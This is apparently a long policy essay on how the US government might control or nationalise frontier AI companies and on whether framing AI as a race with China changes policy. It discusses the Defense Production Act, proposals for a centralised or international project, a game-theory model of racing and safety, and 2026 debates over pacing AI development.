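| Priority orders | First call on chips, equipment and data centres | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Act does not cover employment contracts |
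| Part ownership | A share of the profits and perhaps some votes | An agreement with the company or a new law | Shares may bring little control |
| Seizure | Data centres, models and the rest of the business | In practice, a new law | The government must pay, and staff may leave |

The Defense Production Act is the law behind the priority orders that the China commission proposed in 2024. It also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that a government could use these powers to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalisation, although the companies would keep their owners. Lawyers disagree about whether the government could do this without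 the approval of Congress or the courts.

Presidents have often used the Act for more limited purposes, including more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could also use it to requisition electricity from power stations. That is doubtful, because Congress let the Act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953, though the government can still decide which customers are served first.

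Seizing a company would be much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes for public use.

Congress has created a state monopoly before, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of nuclear weapons material and the factories that made it. But the government had paid for those factories and already owned nearly all of them, so it had few private shareholders to compensate.

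Part ownership is easier to arrange. In 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for grants the company was already due. But it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The stake could make money for the public without giving officials much influence over Intel's chips.

### Would the researchers stay?

No AI company has been nationalised, so the evidence on whether staff would stay after a takeover comes from other disputes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it reinstated him within days. A government that took over a frontier AI company could similarly own its buildings and computers but lose the staff who know how to use them.

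Military work has also provoked resistance. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But many researchers accept defence work, and many more might in a war, as physicists did in the 1940s.

Secrecy would be another obstacle. Many leading AI researchers are not American citizens, and a classified project might have to exclude them or wait months for security clearances. A lack of clearances hampered Strategic Computing's work for the Navy in the 1980s.

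A government is probably least likely to lose staff if it contracts with the companies, because researchers keep their employer, colleagues and pay. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on contractors, and the Genesis Mission does too. Seizing the companies is most likely to drive staff away, particularly if it makes their shares worthless.

### The dispute over public ownership in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock and put the shares into a fund run by an independent commission (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. It would make payments to Americans and support health care, education and housing.

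Sanders mainly wants to share the wealth from AI, not speed up its development. His plan depends on a tax because buying the same shares at market prices would cost more than 50 times the annual budget of a new Manhattan Project. Opponents would almost certainly challenge the plan in court as a seizure of property without compensation.

A smaller public stake has unusually broad support. Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not accept 50%, according to people who knew about the conversation. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) also quotes Trump describing a possible "partnership with the American public". None of these statements commits a company to giving up control.

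The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should take over the AI companies and that their owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He sees this as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few wealthy owners should control such a dangerous technology. He cites AI researchers who warn of human extinction as evidence of the danger.

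Ackerman also criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. He says it would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He treats this threshold as permission to cause smaller harms, but a company can still be liable for those under other laws.

Ackerman is more persuasive when he argues that people who believe their product might kill everyone should not be free to decide alone whether to build it. But this justifies strict public control more clearly than it justifies public ownership. He proposes to carry out his plan through the Defense Production Act, which does not authorise seizure without compensation.

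Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, opposes both outright government ownership and public shareholdings. He calls the first "hard" nationalisation and the second "soft" nationalisation in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that both would require officials to choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition is a better way to find out what works. He prefers to deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

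The history of government AI programmes partly supports Thierer's objection. Strategic Computing spent heavily on expert systems and largely passed over neural networks. But a government can own shares in a company without choosing its research projects, so his objection applies less to a fund with no control over management than to a single state laboratory.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a milder form of state control, under which the government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Sacks was talking about regulation, but public ownership could make the problem worse, because a government that depended on dividends from the largest AI companies would have a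 financial reason to protect them.

### One project or several?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western AGI projects would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought was much less sure how merging them would affect security and competition with China.

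The best argument that a single project would be faster is that it could pool the companies' computers and stop them from duplicating each other's work. But it would take time to combine teams that use different software and, in Google's case, mostly different chips. The companies' customers would lose much of the computing power they rely on. A single project may also commit to the wrong approach, whereas separate companies can try several.

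Security is a better reason for the government to get involved. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier company, and that the companies are also vulnerable to sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research from RAND suggesting that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable states without government help. Spies would mainly steal a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

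A single project would have fewer sites to guard than several companies, and the intelligence agencies could help protect them. But it would be the most valuable target in the world, and announcing it might lead rivals to try harder. The Manhattan Project had its own towns, armed guards and strict secrecy, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The government could also help the companies improve their security without merging them.

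A single project could improve safety by removing the pressure to release a model before an American competitor does. If its managers found a dangerous problem, they could stop without losing customers to another company. But they would still worry about China, and Forethought said a state project might lead China to speed up its own work.

Companies may be able to slow down together without merging. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that they agree on a series of limits. A company would cross each one only when it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on loss, which measures how many errors a model makes, after the first stage of training, when it predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems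 and write code. A voluntary agreement would also need a way to deal with a company that broke it.

Concentration of power is harder to solve. If one project had the only frontier model, whoever controlled it could use it for surveillance, cyberattacks or political advantage, and nobody else would have a comparable system to detect or resist this. Today's companies check each other imperfectly, though a few executives already hold a great deal of power. Merging the companies would leave even fewer people in control and connect them directly to the state's police and armed forces.

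### Rules for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse does not recommend a centralised project but sets out how to make one safer if the US government builds it. The proposal, based partly on interviews with experts, has seven features:

- a system for reporting dangers quickly to the people in charge
- rules for pausing, which both technical staff and leaders could invoke
- a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before training new models
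- internal auditors, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe
- a division to follow other countries' progress and prepare for crises
- research on ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI
- limits on how far AI systems may carry out AI research themselves

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever they increased a model's effective compute by a set amount. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. The teams would also report as soon as a model showed any ability on a preset list, such as a dangerous skill in biology. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for pausing, to give leaders time to react.

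For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project's staff could also raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each objection instead of just recording it.

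The Manhattan Project shows why such a channel might be needed. In July 1945 about 70 of its scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, but it did not reach him before the bombing.

A rule to pause would be the hardest to follow. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to be willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. But a government would probably start such a project because it feared losing a race, and its managers' careers and budgets would depend on continuing. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although it had begun mainly because of fear of a German bomb. A board with powers set by Congress could resist pressure to continue better than one that the project's director could dismiss.

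### A CERN for AI

Some people would prefer an international project to a national one, and they often suggest CERN as the model. European governments founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They share its costs, and its founding treaty bars military work and requires it to publish its results.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint laboratory for research on AI safety, which would have access to advanced models and a lot of compute. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the only organisation in the world that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The laboratory could operate alongside the companies, but the consortium would require the United States and China to shut down their own leading projects.

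CERN became a leader in its field partly because its members built accelerators that were too expensive for most countries and had no commercial use. AI companies already have larger computers than an international laboratory could easily afford. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has estimated that a European equivalent for AI would cost about €30–35 billion in its first three years. Meta alone plans to invest several times that in 2026.

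Copying CERN's openness would also be a problem. If an international laboratory published its most capable models, any state or criminal group could use them. If it kept them secret, its members would have to trust each other's scientists and agree on who could use the results.

Forethought has suggested another model: Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with a majority. An American government might accept similar terms for AI because it would keep most of the control, but China would have little reason to join.

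A safety research laboratory seems the most practical of these ideas. It could develop tests for dangerous abilities and ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement, and publish much of this work without giving away a frontier model. Ho and colleagues warned that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, and that those companies might refuse to give outsiders access. Governments would therefore have to secure that access by contract or law before the laboratory could do its work.

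## Does describing AI as a race change what governments and companies do?

Describing AI as a race has changed how American officials and companies argue for their policies, but there is less evidence that it has changed laws or budgets. The clearest legal change is the restriction on chip exports to China, which began in 2022. In other cases, people have mostly used the race to defend decisions they already wanted to make. Race talk could still do serious harm if it leads developers to neglect safety or frightens a rival state into sabotaging an American project.

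### Race talk and real races

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one state will win. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) quotes Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026.

Neither of them explained what would count as winning. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies matter too.

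*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of describing AI as a race from those of an actual race. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages officials to treat AI as a security matter and cut short public debate. It can also persuade a country to start racing. In an actual race, developers may skimp on safety, and tension between states may lead to conflict.

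A race can also exist without anyone describing it as one. OpenAI and Google would compete for customers even if no official mentioned China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that the only existing race to AGI is between mostly American companies, and that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many scholars also object to applying the term "arms race" to AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. But they accept that there could be an arms race in military uses of AI.

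### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects safety. Each team in their model has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

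The result also depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that there are two teams with *e* = 1, and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The teams' choices depend on what they know:

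- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* ÷ 2.
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = its lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2. Team A wins in all three cases, but at very different levels of risk. The last column gives the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

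| What the teams know | A's safety level | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

More information therefore makes this race more dangerous. When both teams know everything, A can see that B is only 0.4 behind. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1, and B could win by cutting its own to just under 0.1. A has to lower its safety level to 0.4 to be sure of winning. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether taking a risk would help, so in this example it takes none.

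In the model, teams are always safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. But if enmity is low and cutting corners speeds up development a lot, teams can be safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

Less enmity also makes the race safer. If *e* were 0.5 and both teams knew everything, A would choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If the teams know nothing and *e* is 1, increasing their number to five lowers the safety level from 1.0 to 0.4.

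Armstrong and colleagues' model omits much of how real developers compete. Every team has the same enmity towards its rivals, and knows any given team's capability either exactly or not at all. Teams choose only once, whereas real developers release many AI models and can learn from accidents. Teams cannot steal or sabotage a rival's work, or sign agreements with each other.

A later model, *To regulate or not* (2019), divides the race into rounds, so the race can be short or long. In the model, unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but only they bear the risk. The model therefore fits a failed product better than a disaster that affects everyone.

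Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any information the teams have is correct. If A wrongly believed that B's capability was 1.5, it would think it was only 0.1 ahead and would choose a safety level of 0.1. The risk of disaster would then be 90%, although B was no closer than before. False talk of a close race could therefore be dangerous if it led a team to believe its rival was closer than it was.

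Evidence from people playing such games is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that unsafe development could result from early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk.

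The result supports the idea that competition can make people less careful. But every group in the experiment faced the same competition, so it doesn't show whether players would have behaved differently if nobody had described the game as a race. The players also risked far less than a government or company would.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

American scientists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb, since Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research, which continued on a small scale.

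The Americans learned only in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, when a team called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Europe to investigate German science, found papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory around that time, after hearing that Germany had given up. Very few of his colleagues did the same. By then the project no longer depended on fear of Germany, because the war against Japan gave the Americans a reason to continue.

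The "missile gap" was a belief, common among Americans between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union had or would soon have many more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The launch of Sputnik made this plausible, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about missile production. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Photographs from new spy satellites helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961. The United States already had more, but Kennedy's government kept building, and the country eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union then expanded its force and overtook the United States in land-based long-range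 missiles around 1970.

The missile gap is the better warning for AI, because the real competition grew after the Americans learned they had been wrong about a Soviet lead. It also shows that information can reduce fear when the leader is far ahead. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader that knows its lead is big enough can take full safety precautions and still win.

An "AI gap" would be harder to disprove than a gap in planes or missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are harder to count and that tests of them are imprecise. Two countries could therefore both believe they were ahead, or both believe they were behind.

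### What changed after DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, who said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. But the Republican Party had already promised in 2024 to repeal it, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason Trump revoked it.

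The table separates what people said about the race from what changed in law or public spending.

| Event | Wording | Money or law |
|---|---|---|
| Release of DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Sacks cited it as a reason to deregulate | Some states and agencies banned the app from official devices. In April the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to allow them |
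| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters said that state laws would help China | The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Its first line says the country is in a race for "global dominance" | Trump signed an order the same day to speed up permits for data centres, but many other proposals needed further action |

The Senate vote is good evidence that race talk doesn't always succeed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of the ban, as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. Even Cruz eventually voted to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal those laws by order.

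Talk of an AI race has been more closely linked to changes in law and spending in two other areas, export controls and defence. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because of concern about who would lead in AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, while officials and defence companies warned about China. AI models' new abilities would have been a reason to spend more anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the warnings.

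American officials have also used the race to defend opposite policies on selling chips to China. Biden's advisers wanted to slow China down by denying it chips. Sacks argued that the United States would win if the rest of the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own.

### How companies use China in lobbying

Companies were citing Chinese competition well before DeepSeek became famous. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese companies get ahead. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later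 concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

OpenAI's advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. The company used competition with China to argue for more data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but his main objection was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

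These examples show that companies believe the argument is useful. They don't show how many politicians it persuaded, or whether the companies believe it themselves. Transformer accepts that some supporters have sincere concerns. It isn't neutral either, since its main funder is a foundation that also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI.

Talk of an AI race may affect China too. When the American AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's account, but it is plausible that such talk in one country could weaken caution in another.

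### Would a national project provoke sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advised the United States against a government push for AGI in the style of the Manhattan Project, according to Fortune (2025). It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Two months earlier, Wang had paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

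The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the argument that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, for example with a cyberattack. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it could threaten other states, and if it loses control, every state is in danger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage.

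*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the work, but preventing theft would give China a stronger reason to attack the project.

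Katzke and Futerman also disagree with the common view that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is also restrained. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
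| **United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back gives the United States an average payoff of 10*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9. But the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *p* would have to be more than 1/2. If winning a race alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

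Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project with three other possibilities.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
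| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development. They give a reasonable explanation for the low misuse rating, which is that a central project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

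They also point out a weakness in deterrence by sabotage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see the work and disrupt it. If developers could train a dangerous model with few chips, rivals might not notice until it was too late.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* reports that Kennedy put the chance of war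 in that crisis at between one in three and even.

The risk of an attack is therefore probably low while AGI seems distant or vague. It would rise if a government announced a project to dominate its rivals and appeared close to succeeding.

### Would holding back give up the lead?

The main argument against the United States waiting is that China might continue. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

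Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reply with an example. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers every possible result of that as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would then build superintelligence, even though doing so risked a catastrophe for humanity.

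The answer changes if American restraint also affects what China does. For example, holding back would be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. There is little sign so far that China has a central AGI project, so an American project meant to beat China could lead China to start one.

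An agreement would work only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. In 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought this was feasible because a superintelligence project would be large and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But in 2026 Anthropic reported training some frontier models with much less compute than outsiders had assumed, which suggests that a secret project could be smaller and harder to find.

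### The debate over pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, but *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wanted the United States to slow down only as far as it could without letting China catch up. Trump also gave China as the reason for his position when a reporter asked whether he would support slowing down. Both men saw China as the rival, but they disagreed about how much caution the American lead allowed.

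In November Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Sacks's estimate of the lead is right, the United States could wait once and still be ahead. But a few such waits could use up the whole lead unless China waited too or faster American research made up for the delay.

Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes him as asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry criticised his essay.

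Armstrong and colleagues' model helps explain why this combination might not work. Suppose both sides know each other's capabilities, the American lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. The United States then chooses a safety level of 0.8. If export controls increased the lead to 0.6 but raised enmity to 0.9, the safety level would fall to about 0.67. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the same controls would allow complete safety. Whether chip controls make AI safer therefore depends partly on how much hostility they cause.

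RAND advised the United States to keep its options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its advice, which rests on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI will become too dangerous to justify its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to limit AI
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can stop dangerous projects at home or abroad

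RAND therefore recommended spending now on safety research, ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, and emergency plans, which would be useful under several strategies. These measures would cost money and might never be needed, but a government that waits until it has decided to slow down could build them too late. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the current American approach to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

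Others want an agreement with China. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development at their AI talks in September. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the two countries make a deal in 2029, open all AI research to inspection and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power.

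Britain has proposed a broader and less demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Countries could probably accept these principles without agreeing to slow down, which makes the compact easier to negotiate but less likely to end a race.

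### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Comparisons with nuclear weapons make race framing more persuasive because they suggest that one side will build something decisive first. Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, thinks the comparison is useful in one way: just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the head of an AI company can make a decision that affects millions of people. But a launch does damage directly, whereas a released AI model does harm mainly through the ways many different people later use it. Gibbons wants the American government to have more time to deal with these threats.

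The historian Adam Tooze made a different objection in a *Financial Times* column in October 2026. He argued that references to the Manhattan Project make AI sound urgent but reassuring, because they recall brilliant scientists helping to win a just war. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but humanity as a whole was not threatened until the hydrogen bomb arrived in the 1950s.

Tooze thinks the biggest difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is who is in charge. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, while AI grew out of search engines and online advertising and now depends on Wall Street for money. When the heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to protect their businesses.

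Tooze's argument also suggests that changing the language could have only a limited effect. If American officials stopped talking about a race with China, the companies would lose a useful argument for lighter regulation, but they would still be competing with each other and have investors to repay.
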